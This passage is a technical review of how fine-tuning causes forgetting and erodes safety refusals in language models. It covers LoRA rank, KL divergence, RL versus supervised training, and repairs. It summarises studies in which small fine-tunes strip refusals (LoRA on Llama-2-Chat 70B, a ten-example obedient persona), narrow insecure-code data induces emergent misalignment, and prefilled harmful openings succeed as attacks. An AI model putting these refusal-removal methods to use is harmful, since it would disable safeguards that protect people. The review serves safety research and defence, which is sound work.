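On this view, the likely damage from an edit depends on what the training examples teach, how hard training pushes the model towards them, and how far the model's outputs move as a result. Whether the edit is a rank-1 adapter, a rank-64 adapter or full training matters little by comparison. Most of the evidence comes from teaching models new skills such as programming, so it applies to alignment edits only indirectly.

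### Measuring forgetting and distance

Comparing edits requires a single number for forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, test a model before and after training on tasks outside the new training data, and average the drops:

forgetting = (1/M) × Σ (accuracy before − accuracy after)

M is the number of old tasks, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model loses ten points on one task and two on another but gains three on a third, its forgetting is (10 + 2 − 3)/3, or 3 points. The average doesn't show the ten-point loss, which matters a great deal if that task is refusing harmful requests.

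Distance is harder to define. Adding up the changes to the weights is a poor guide, because a large change to some weights may leave the answers as they were while a small change to others alters them completely. Researchers therefore usually compare outputs. If P stands for the original model's probabilities for each possible reply x, and Q for the edited model's, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

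Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and the original model refuses 90% of the time. If the edited model refuses 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If it refuses 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The refusal rate changes four times as much in the second case, but the divergence is ten times as large.

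*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that KL divergence isn't a true distance, although researchers often call it one. Swapping P and Q in the second case, for example, gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. The result also depends on the prompts. An edited model may stay very close to the original on coding questions but move far from it on requests for poisons.

### How much a low rank protects

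The belief that adapters forget less comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which compares full training of Llama-2-7B with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method and measured what the model retained by its average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

After training on programming instructions, the model scored 0.414 on these tests with full training and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. But the adapter also learned less, solving about 42% of HumanEval's programming problems at an intermediate stage of training, while full training reached nearly 50% at its best. The rank-256 adapter is more informative because it matched full training on HumanEval and still forgot less. Two standard ways of restraining full training, weight decay and dropout, did not achieve this.

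In mathematics, the adapter's advantage almost disappeared. At the end of training, the old-task score was 0.567 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.559 with full training. Full training offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

The subject of the training data made a larger difference than the method. With full training, the old-task score was 0.145 lower after programming than after mathematics, whereas switching from full training to a rank-64 adapter raised the score after programming by 0.095. The mathematics dataset was larger, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that worked mathematics problems are mostly English prose, so they resemble the model's earlier training data more than code does.

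The study supports the view that data matter more than rank, but rank still had an effect in these experiments. Models trained at higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, so a developer could use rank to choose a point on this trade-off.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues call the strong new directions that adapters introduce intruder dimensions. They apply singular value decomposition to each matrix before and after training, and count a strong direction y in the trained matrix as an intruder if

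max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the directions of the original matrix, the maximum is over i, and ε is a threshold that the researchers choose. Since the original directions together span the whole space, y must be a mixture of them. An intruder dimension mixes a little of very many, so it resembles none in particular.

Adapters with ranks as high as 256 put intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of Llama-2-7B's weight matrices. Full training and a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics almost never did. Shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting, while shrinking original directions of similar strength increased it. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting.

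When the researchers trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa, a small, older language model, higher learning rates produced more intruders. The number of intruders correlated with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, the adapters forgot more than a fully fine-tuned model did. On Llama-2-7B, the correlation between intruders and forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

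Keeping the scaling constant α at 8 for every rank, instead of setting it to twice the rank, gave similar accuracy on the new task but more intruders and more forgetting. Some published comparisons of ranks may therefore partly reflect differences in scaling.

These results also count against the claim that only learning and distance matter. With ordinary settings, RoBERTa forgot less with adapters than with full training even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, so less learning doesn't fully explain the difference. But knowing that an adapter has rank 8 isn't enough to predict whether it will forget more or less than full training.

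### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They started from a difference between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy answers someone else wrote, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable.

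Researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised learning, using different settings. They then compared models that did equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. The supervised models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

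Shenfeld and colleagues used a small substitute for a language model, because running reinforcement learning to completion many times on a real one would have taken too much compute. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the digit task, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer "2", "4" or "8" for a picture of a 6. The network therefore had many equally correct ways to behave, just as a language model can word a correct answer in many ways. They measured forgetting by the loss of accuracy on clothing.

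On the digit task, forgetting followed the same curve under both training methods when plotted against KL(original‖edited). The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The table shows how much of the variation other quantities explained.

| Predictor of forgetting in the digit network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖edited) | 0.96 |
| KL(edited‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another measure of change in the outputs | 0.80 |
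| Change in the weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the activations, by two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

It is surprising that the divergence predicts forgetting, because the divergence is measured only on images of digits and the forgetting only on images of clothing. If the relationship held for language models, a developer could estimate the damage to old skills without testing any of them.

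Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depended on the distance moved or on the training method. They calculated which set of correct labels would move the network least, and used it for supervised training. This network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning had an advantage because it changed the outputs less, and supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

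The figure of 0.96 comes from the digit network, and the corresponding figure for the language models was 0.71. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the higher number without mentioning this. Every method in the experiments changed the weights at full rank, so they could not compare the effect of rank with that of KL divergence. They show that distance matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning, but not that it matters more than an adapter's rank.

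### A weaker correlation in broader tests

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The old tasks included two safety tests. Supervised training on MMLU raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

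So they agree with Shenfeld and colleagues about the two methods, but they found a weaker link with KL divergence. The table gives the average points lost on old tasks for two of the models, with KL(original‖edited) in brackets. "Own answers" means supervised training on correct answers that the original model wrote, and "outside answers" means supervised training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

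| Model | New task | Reinforcement learning | Own answers | Outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 1.6 (2.6) | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) |
| | MMLU | 0.3 (4.1) | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) |
| | Countdown | −0.6 (70.6) | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 0.6 (1.5) | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) |
| | MMLU | 0.5 (0.4) | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) |
| | Countdown | 0.9 (34.9) | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) |

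In every row, reinforcement learning moved the model least and caused the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows, both for IFEval. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. Reinforcement learning on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 without any forgetting, while supervised training on MMLU moved Qwen by only 3.0 and caused 14 points of forgetting.

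Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models explained 71%.

The lower figure may slightly understate the relationship with KL divergence. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL value from only 100 examples. The Countdown values are so large that they probably add up differences over every token of long replies. If so, pooling them with the other tasks mixes different scales, and the relationship might still be close within one task. On present evidence, KL divergence can distinguish a gentle training method from a harsh one, but no single value marks a safe limit for all tasks.

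### Why a model's own answers move it less

Training a model on its own answers tends to keep it close to where it started. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to a question can be worded in two ways. The original model gives the first wording 60% of the time, the second 3%, and a wrong answer the other 37%. If the developer samples answers from the model and keeps only the correct ones, about 95% will have the first wording and 5% the second. A model that learned these proportions would always answer correctly, and KL(edited‖original) would be ln(1/0.63), or about 0.46.

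If an outside expert wrote the training answers and always used the second wording, a model that learned to do the same would also always be right, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5. The extra movement comes entirely from replacing a wording the model already preferred and does not improve accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that sampling from the original model and discarding the wrong answers gives the lowest KL(edited‖original) of any distribution that contains only correct answers. Reinforcement learning repeats a step of this kind many times. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, it ends at the fully correct model closest to the original, among those the training can reach.

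Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which might have explained its advantage. A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions tested this. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources preserved them about as poorly as supervised training. Preserving old skills therefore depended on the source of the answers, not on whether training included wrong ones.

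The training answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. In the table above, answers that the original model wrote before training still led to severe forgetting. As training changes the model, those answers stop being typical of it. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

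ThinkSafe had already obtained good combinations of safety and reasoning by training a model on refusals it wrote itself, which fits the general idea. But if answers from the original model are often not enough, it isn't clear why they worked there. Perhaps refusals require a smaller change than mathematics does. The approach also needs the model to produce the desired behaviour at least sometimes, and a model that almost never refuses will supply few refusals to learn from. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, even the counterpart of reinforcement learning began to forget when the target was far from the starting point.

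### Learning rate, batch size and choice of data

Some damage blamed on fine-tuning may come from careless settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction set known to weaken refusals. With the usual settings, the attack success rate was 15.96%. After they adjusted the learning rate, the number of examples per training step and the length of training, it fell to 4.62%, while the model remained about as useful.

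They suggest that the original model sits in a "safety basin", a region of nearby weights that preserve its refusals. Large steps, or noisy ones based on few examples, can carry the model out of this region early in training, while smaller, steadier steps let it learn the task without leaving. Consistent with this, they reduced the rate to about 3% by keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model closer to its starting point.

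The choice of data mattered at least as much. With Alpaca, another instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 18.46%. With a third dataset, ORCA, the rate was zero with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. The ORCA models were still at least as useful as the others. ORCA resembled an existing safety dataset slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the similarity was so low that Kim and colleagues doubt it explains the result.

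These rates come from keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase. This method can misclassify individual replies, but it probably can't explain a difference as large as the one between Alpaca and ORCA.

Low learning rates tend to teach the new task less well, and they don't protect every model. *DataRx* (2026) compares learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The higher rate caused a much greater loss of safety in all three models but generally taught them the new task better. Mistral, which had the weakest refusals at the start, lost much of its safety even at the lower rate. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off for old skills. Supervised training at a low rate preserved more of them but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

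Fine-tuning with an adapter still requires careful settings. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks often weakens safety, even with LoRA.

### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Research on emergent misalignment shows that even a rank-1 adapter can be harmful, depending on its training data, so a low rank does not necessarily limit how much a model's behaviour changes. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

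*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. Following earlier work, its experiments include a single rank-1 adapter, which can be enough to produce the effect. The effect was also sensitive to surface features of the data, so it may be less robust than commonly thought.

The scaling settings help explain how a rank-1 adapter can move a model far. The rank-1 adapter had an α of 256, and a rank-32 adapter in the same study had an α of 64. Under the usual α/r scaling, their multipliers are 256 and 2. The rank-1 adapter could push in only one direction, but very hard, much like a steering vector at high strength.

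A low rank may even make the side effects worse. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the model's 800 replies (about 27) were both coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% of 800 (about two) after full training on the same data. Full training used a higher learning rate, so gentler settings can't explain why it produced fewer misaligned replies.

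The proposed explanation for the difference between small adapters and full training is capacity. A small adapter can't easily learn all the details of insecure code, but it can make such code more probable by strengthening a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. That tendency then shows up everywhere, not just in code. Full training has enough capacity to learn the coding flaws themselves, so it doesn't need to rely on the general tendency.

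The data still had a larger effect than the method. When Drake and Eberstadt used full training on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, more than 20% of the replies were misaligned. But their comparison of methods on insecure code is the clearest evidence here that rank matters. They also conclude that the size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference between methods. A change in the model's outputs could still explain it, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes are poor predictors. Drake and Eberstadt's study covers one model family, and some of its results come from a single training run.

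### Common ground with the other positions

Supporters of low-rank safety training and those who stress distance can accept the same experimental results. If a refusal adapter hardly changes a model's outputs on mathematics, both would expect its mathematical ability to survive. Mou and colleagues' adapters changed most layers' weights more than full training did, yet disturbed the activations less on harmless prompts. The model's behaviour on those prompts explains this more easily than the size of the edit does. The two sides disagree about the cause. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theorem, the rank itself protects the old skill, but if distance is what matters, a gentler form of full training might work just as well.

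Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive their square law for the rise in cross-entropy by assuming that the original model has learned its data perfectly. Under that assumption, the rise equals KL(original‖steered), so the law is also a formula for how far steering moves the model.

Distance is least helpful for detecting the damage that Goyal and Daumé found, where capability scores hardly changed but jailbreaks worked more often. The average divergence can be small even when the model has changed a lot in one place. If an edit reduces the chance of a refusal at the first token from 90% to 50%, the divergence there is 0.37, but the average over a 200-token reply is less than 0.002 if the other tokens are unaffected. To notice this, a developer would have to measure the divergence on harmful and jailbroken prompts, especially at the start of the reply. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only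 on the new task, and none of their six older benchmarks tested refusals.

### Equal distance, different rank

To test whether rank matters apart from distance, researchers would need to compare edits that move a model equally far. They could train adapters of rank 1, 16 and 256, as well as the full model, on the same refusal data at several learning rates. They would save many checkpoints during training, select those with the same KL divergence from the original model and the same refusal rate on plain harmful requests, then test them on old skills, harmless requests and jailbreaks. They could include a steering vector by adjusting its strength until the divergence matched.

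If the selected versions all forgot roughly the same amount, a developer could choose the cheapest form and focus on limiting the distance moved. If low-rank versions forgot less at the same distance, that would support Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation. If they forgot more, the likely causes would be intruder dimensions or the shortcut that Drake and Eberstadt describe.

No existing study quite settles the question. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning at equal accuracy, but not at equal KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the divergence but used only full-rank changes. An experiment to settle it would need to vary rank while holding divergence fixed, and to match divergence separately on ordinary and harmful prompts, because two edits that move a model equally far from the original on mathematics problems may move it very different distances on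 requests for a weapon.

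## Why refusals fail before knowledge does

All three positions depend on how easily refusals break. If refusals were as robust as knowledge, an edit that left MMLU scores unchanged would probably leave refusals unchanged too, but if they break much more easily, even a small edit needs separate safety tests. Most of the evidence comes from benign fine-tuning, where refusals usually fail before knowledge does. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the model has lost its refusals or only stopped expressing them.

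### The first experiments

In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that very little training can weaken a model's refusals. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%.

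The experiment most similar to an alignment edit used ten examples to give the model a new, fully obedient persona. None of the examples contained harmful content, but the share of harmful answers still rose from zero to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% on Llama-2.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) deliberately removed refusals with adapters. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the adapted one refused five. Its MMLU score rose from 62% to 63%. Neither a large model nor a low rank therefore protects refusals when the training data discourage them.

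### One hundred ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed study of unintended damage in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or training a rank-32 adapter. The table shows averages over two runs. They measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

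| Model | Training | Attack success | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| | full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| | full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% |
| | full, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
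| | full, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% | 77.5% |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% | 86.6% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% | 86.6% |

Llama with the adapter was the clearest case of a model refusing less often while keeping most of its knowledge. After 5,000 examples, it answered nearly half of the harmful requests, although its MMLU score had fallen by only 3.3 points and its BoolQ score had risen. Attack success barely rose for Qwen with the adapter.

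Full training damaged knowledge as well. Llama lost 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples, although Guo and colleagues call the loss of capability comparatively limited. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so it is fairer to count only the part of the score above that. By this measure, Llama lost 31% of its knowledge score after 100 examples, along with 74% of its safe responses. After 5,000 examples, it had lost 93% of the knowledge score and 69% of the safe responses. Under full training, refusals failed sooner than knowledge, but the eventual loss of knowledge was larger.

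The adapter may have done well at 100 examples because it changed the model less, so the result doesn't prove that its low rank protected the model. Full training used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 20 examples, while the adapter used 0.0002 and batches of 32. Five passes through 100 examples therefore gave full training 25 updates and the adapter at most 20. An adapter also starts with no effect on the model. The rise to 44.8% on Llama suggests that the adapter delayed the damage.

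More safety training beforehand helped little. Guo and colleagues first trained some models on another 256 or about 10,000 safety examples, which reduced attack success to zero. After full training on 100 ordinary examples, Llama's attack success rose again to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. With the adapter it rose to 24.5% and 11.0%, both higher than the 2.4% for the model without extra safety training. Qwen with the adapter stayed below 3%. When the extra training used direct preference optimisation, Llama's attack success still rose from zero to 67%.

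Some researchers had blamed a few unusual examples that push the weights in directions harmful to safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success on the original Llama still reached 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another. With random examples it was 76.2%, so conflict makes the damage worse, but ordinary examples are enough to cause it.

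### How common the damage is

Other groups found smaller losses. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after grade-school mathematics, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after conversation summaries. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on database queries through OpenAI's service raised its attack success rate from zero to 12.4%, while its MMLU score stayed at about 86.4%.

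This fragility is common but not universal. Gemma-1.1-7B hardly changed on the same three tasks. In an earlier experiment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), its attack success rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

Fine-tuning can still weaken refusals in larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter trained on Dolly substantially increased harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

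### Late layers that no longer produce a refusal

Guo and colleagues explain the damage as follows. A model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining. Safety training connects that representation to a refusal, mostly in the last layers. Benign fine-tuning disturbs the connection but leaves the representation in place, so the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it. Knowledge depends on more directions in the weights, so the same disturbance affects it less.

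Part of their evidence concerns curvature, which describes how strongly an output reacts to small changes in the weights. If Δθ is a small change to the weights of a safety-trained model, then on harmful requests

KL(original‖edited) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher matrix. It is the average of ggᵀ, and g lists how much each weight affects the log-probability of the reply. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Guo and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix, once from 100 harmful requests with refusals and once from 100 science questions with correct answers.

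In the original Llama, the strongest of the 64 directions examined accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science. Safety training lowered the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 ordinary examples, it rose again in the last layers. In the final layer's down-projection, it rose 11.2-fold, while the curvature for science rose only 1.2-fold.

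Much of this would happen whatever had caused the damage. Guo and colleagues took their harmful requests from a safety-training set. On such requests, g is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse, and grows as refusal becomes less likely. Curvature should therefore fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops. But it rose only in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, and this difference between layers is the informative part of the result.

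They also looked at what the model was leaning towards after each layer. Normally, only the last layer's activation goes through the output matrix, which gives every possible token a score. Guo and colleagues applied that matrix to every layer's activation at the point where the reply begins, and computed

margin = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any compliance token)

In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, and the refusal score never overtook it. Some tendency to refuse had clearly survived, but a high score for the word "sorry" doesn't directly measure whether the model still recognised harm.

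The third kind of evidence, activation patching, changes the model's activations and observes what follows. Guo and colleagues ran the safety-trained and damaged models on the same harmful request, copied the safety-trained model's activation after one layer into the damaged model, and let the damaged model finish. They measured recovery as

effect = (patched margin − damaged margin) / (safety-trained margin − damaged margin)

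so that 1 means complete recovery. The effect grew with depth, and a patch after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative.

Patching the final layer is almost guaranteed to give a figure close to 100%, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after it. The weaker restoration from patches at earlier layers is more informative, because there the damaged model's later layers received an undamaged activation and still moved it towards compliance. This isn't conclusive, since the patch covered only the position where the reply begins, and later layers could still use damaged activations from the words of the request. The test also used a fully fine-tuned Llama, so adapters might cause damage differently.

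In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that late layers are important more generally. They used three methods to teach Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse, and the effect of patching peaked in the late layers for every combination of model and method. But the parts responsible varied. In Llama, one attention head mattered most after ordinary refusal training, while an MLP at the end of the network mattered most when the training answers included reasoning. A repair aimed at one matrix might therefore fail on a model that was trained differently.

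### Whether the model still recognises harm

The least certain part of the late-layer account is the claim that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that this holds for models that take spoken requests. After fine-tuning on harmless speech, the activations' component along the refusal direction collapsed in roughly the last quarter of the layers, while the part that processes sound was frozen. But that part only prepares the input for the language model, which must still work out that a request is harmful, so freezing it doesn't show that the model kept this ability.

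Roh and colleagues also state that text models lose both the recognition of harm and the refusal. This contradicts Guo and colleagues, but Roh and colleagues cite earlier papers for it and did not measure it themselves. Their own repair is more persuasive evidence that recognition survives. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought jailbreak success on one of their two tests close to zero in all three audio models, and a model that could no longer recognise harm could hardly have followed that instruction.

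Harmful training data seem to affect the representation too. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on such data cut their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also rotated the directions that mark harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.58, so the representation changed considerably but didn't vanish. Benign data may disturb it less, though the late-layer experiments don't include this measurement.

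### The first few words of a reply

Qi and colleagues offer an older explanation, based on position in the reply instead of layer, which Xiong and colleagues applied to steering. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues compared the model with the version without safety training on harmful answers, the KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

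The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether it is harmful, even in a model without safety training. Llama-2 without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed by making apologetic openings likely. It gives the model little training signal to change the rest of the reply, because its examples almost never show a reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

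If this is right, protecting the opening during fine-tuning should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues tested that by multiplying each token's influence on training by

w = 2σ(β(log p₀ − log p))

where p₀ and p are the original and current probabilities of the token in the training answer, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 50%. With β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w is 0.08 and learning almost stops. With β at 0.1, the value for every token after the fifth, w is still 0.92.

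Ordinary fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting changes to five tokens held the rate to 3.2% and lowered the summaries' quality score only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. The tradeoff was worse for mathematics, where the limit lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% and ordinary fine-tuning had raised attack success by less than two points.

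The two explanations fit together well because Guo and colleagues computed their margin and made their patches only at the point where the reply begins. Their evidence about late layers is also evidence about the first token, and the damage may lie mostly in how the late layers choose that token.

Much of this fragility comes from the way developers usually teach refusal, since different training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal partway through, mixed with ordinary instructions. An attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%, and the model lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) achieves something similar by changing the order of the training examples. Its models suppressed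 unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard preference training.

### Whether everything learned late is fragile

Refusals might fail first only because models learn them last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to keep the behaviour they learned in their original training, and return to it quickly when later training conflicts with their safety training. If this explanation is right, other recently learned behaviour should also be easy to undo.

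In a small test, Guo and colleagues taught both models facts from news articles, then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Qwen's score on the news facts rose from 32.1 to 39.4 after the teaching and fell only to 37.9 after the fine-tuning. Llama's rose by 1.6 points and then fell by 6.4. Their other comparison, with science questions, is less informative because Llama already scored 92.6% before they taught it any science and 90.9% afterwards. Only Qwen had gained much new knowledge that it could lose, and it kept most of it. This favours the view that refusals are unusually fragile, but the evidence comes from one model.

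### Recovery from a handful of examples

Refusals also return quickly. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair did not restore knowledge, as expected, because refusal examples don't teach subjects such as history or law. For a Llama model fully fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary examples, MMLU was 27.6% before the repair and 28.1% after it. The repair usually did little harm to other capabilities, though BoolQ fell by 10.6 points on this model and by 13.0 on the corresponding Qwen.

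Zhang and colleagues took models that had been fine-tuned on summaries and trained them ten times on a single safety example. Attack success fell from 30.9% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B, from 45.2% to 18.5% on Mistral-7B and from 33.9% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, while summary scores stayed within 0.3 points. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, and attack success returned to zero.

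They explain this by the similarity of refusal examples. When they computed the weight changes for these examples, the 20 strongest directions held 86% to 95% of the squared strength, depending on the model. The changes for a single general refusal overlapped by 75% to 94% with the average over the full set of 256 examples, so one example can stand in for hundreds.

All three open models ended up safer than before the fine-tuning, including Mistral, which had started at 23.6%. If the repair had only uncovered the old refusals, the rates should have returned to their old values. It seems more likely that the example added a new tendency to refuse, which might also cause over-refusal. Both groups measured recovery mainly with plain harmful requests and general benchmarks, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

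### Hidden refusals and lost refusals

Damage that ten examples can undo arguably isn't erosion. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, in forgetting generally, performance often drops because the model has stopped applying its knowledge to the task, not because it has lost the knowledge.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how this can happen to facts. They trained a model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new ones. In one version of the experiment, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on them, and then declined slowly and permanently.

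In their simplified model of memory, the internal signals for different facts share a common component of strength α. Training on new facts therefore moves the representation h of every old fact in the same direction:

rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

If the errors on the new facts all point the same way, the resulting shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. The slow decline comes from smaller changes that vary from fact to fact and build up.

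Something similar may happen to refusals. The Alpaca examples all push the model towards answering, and harmful requests probably resemble ordinary ones enough to be affected too. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a similar cause, a general rise in compliance. A shared push would explain why 100 random examples do so much damage and why a few refusals reverse it. In Palit and colleagues' model, old facts reappear because the shift eventually gets in the way of learning the new ones. A readiness to answer doesn't get in the way of learning the Alpaca examples, which may be why refusals don't reappear by themselves.

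Quick recovery, however, is good evidence that refusals survived only if a model that had never learned to refuse would take much longer to learn. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the reply with an apology reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They argue that the recognition of harm must have survived, because an apology adds no knowledge about safety, but Qi and colleagues saw the same effect in models that had never had safety training.

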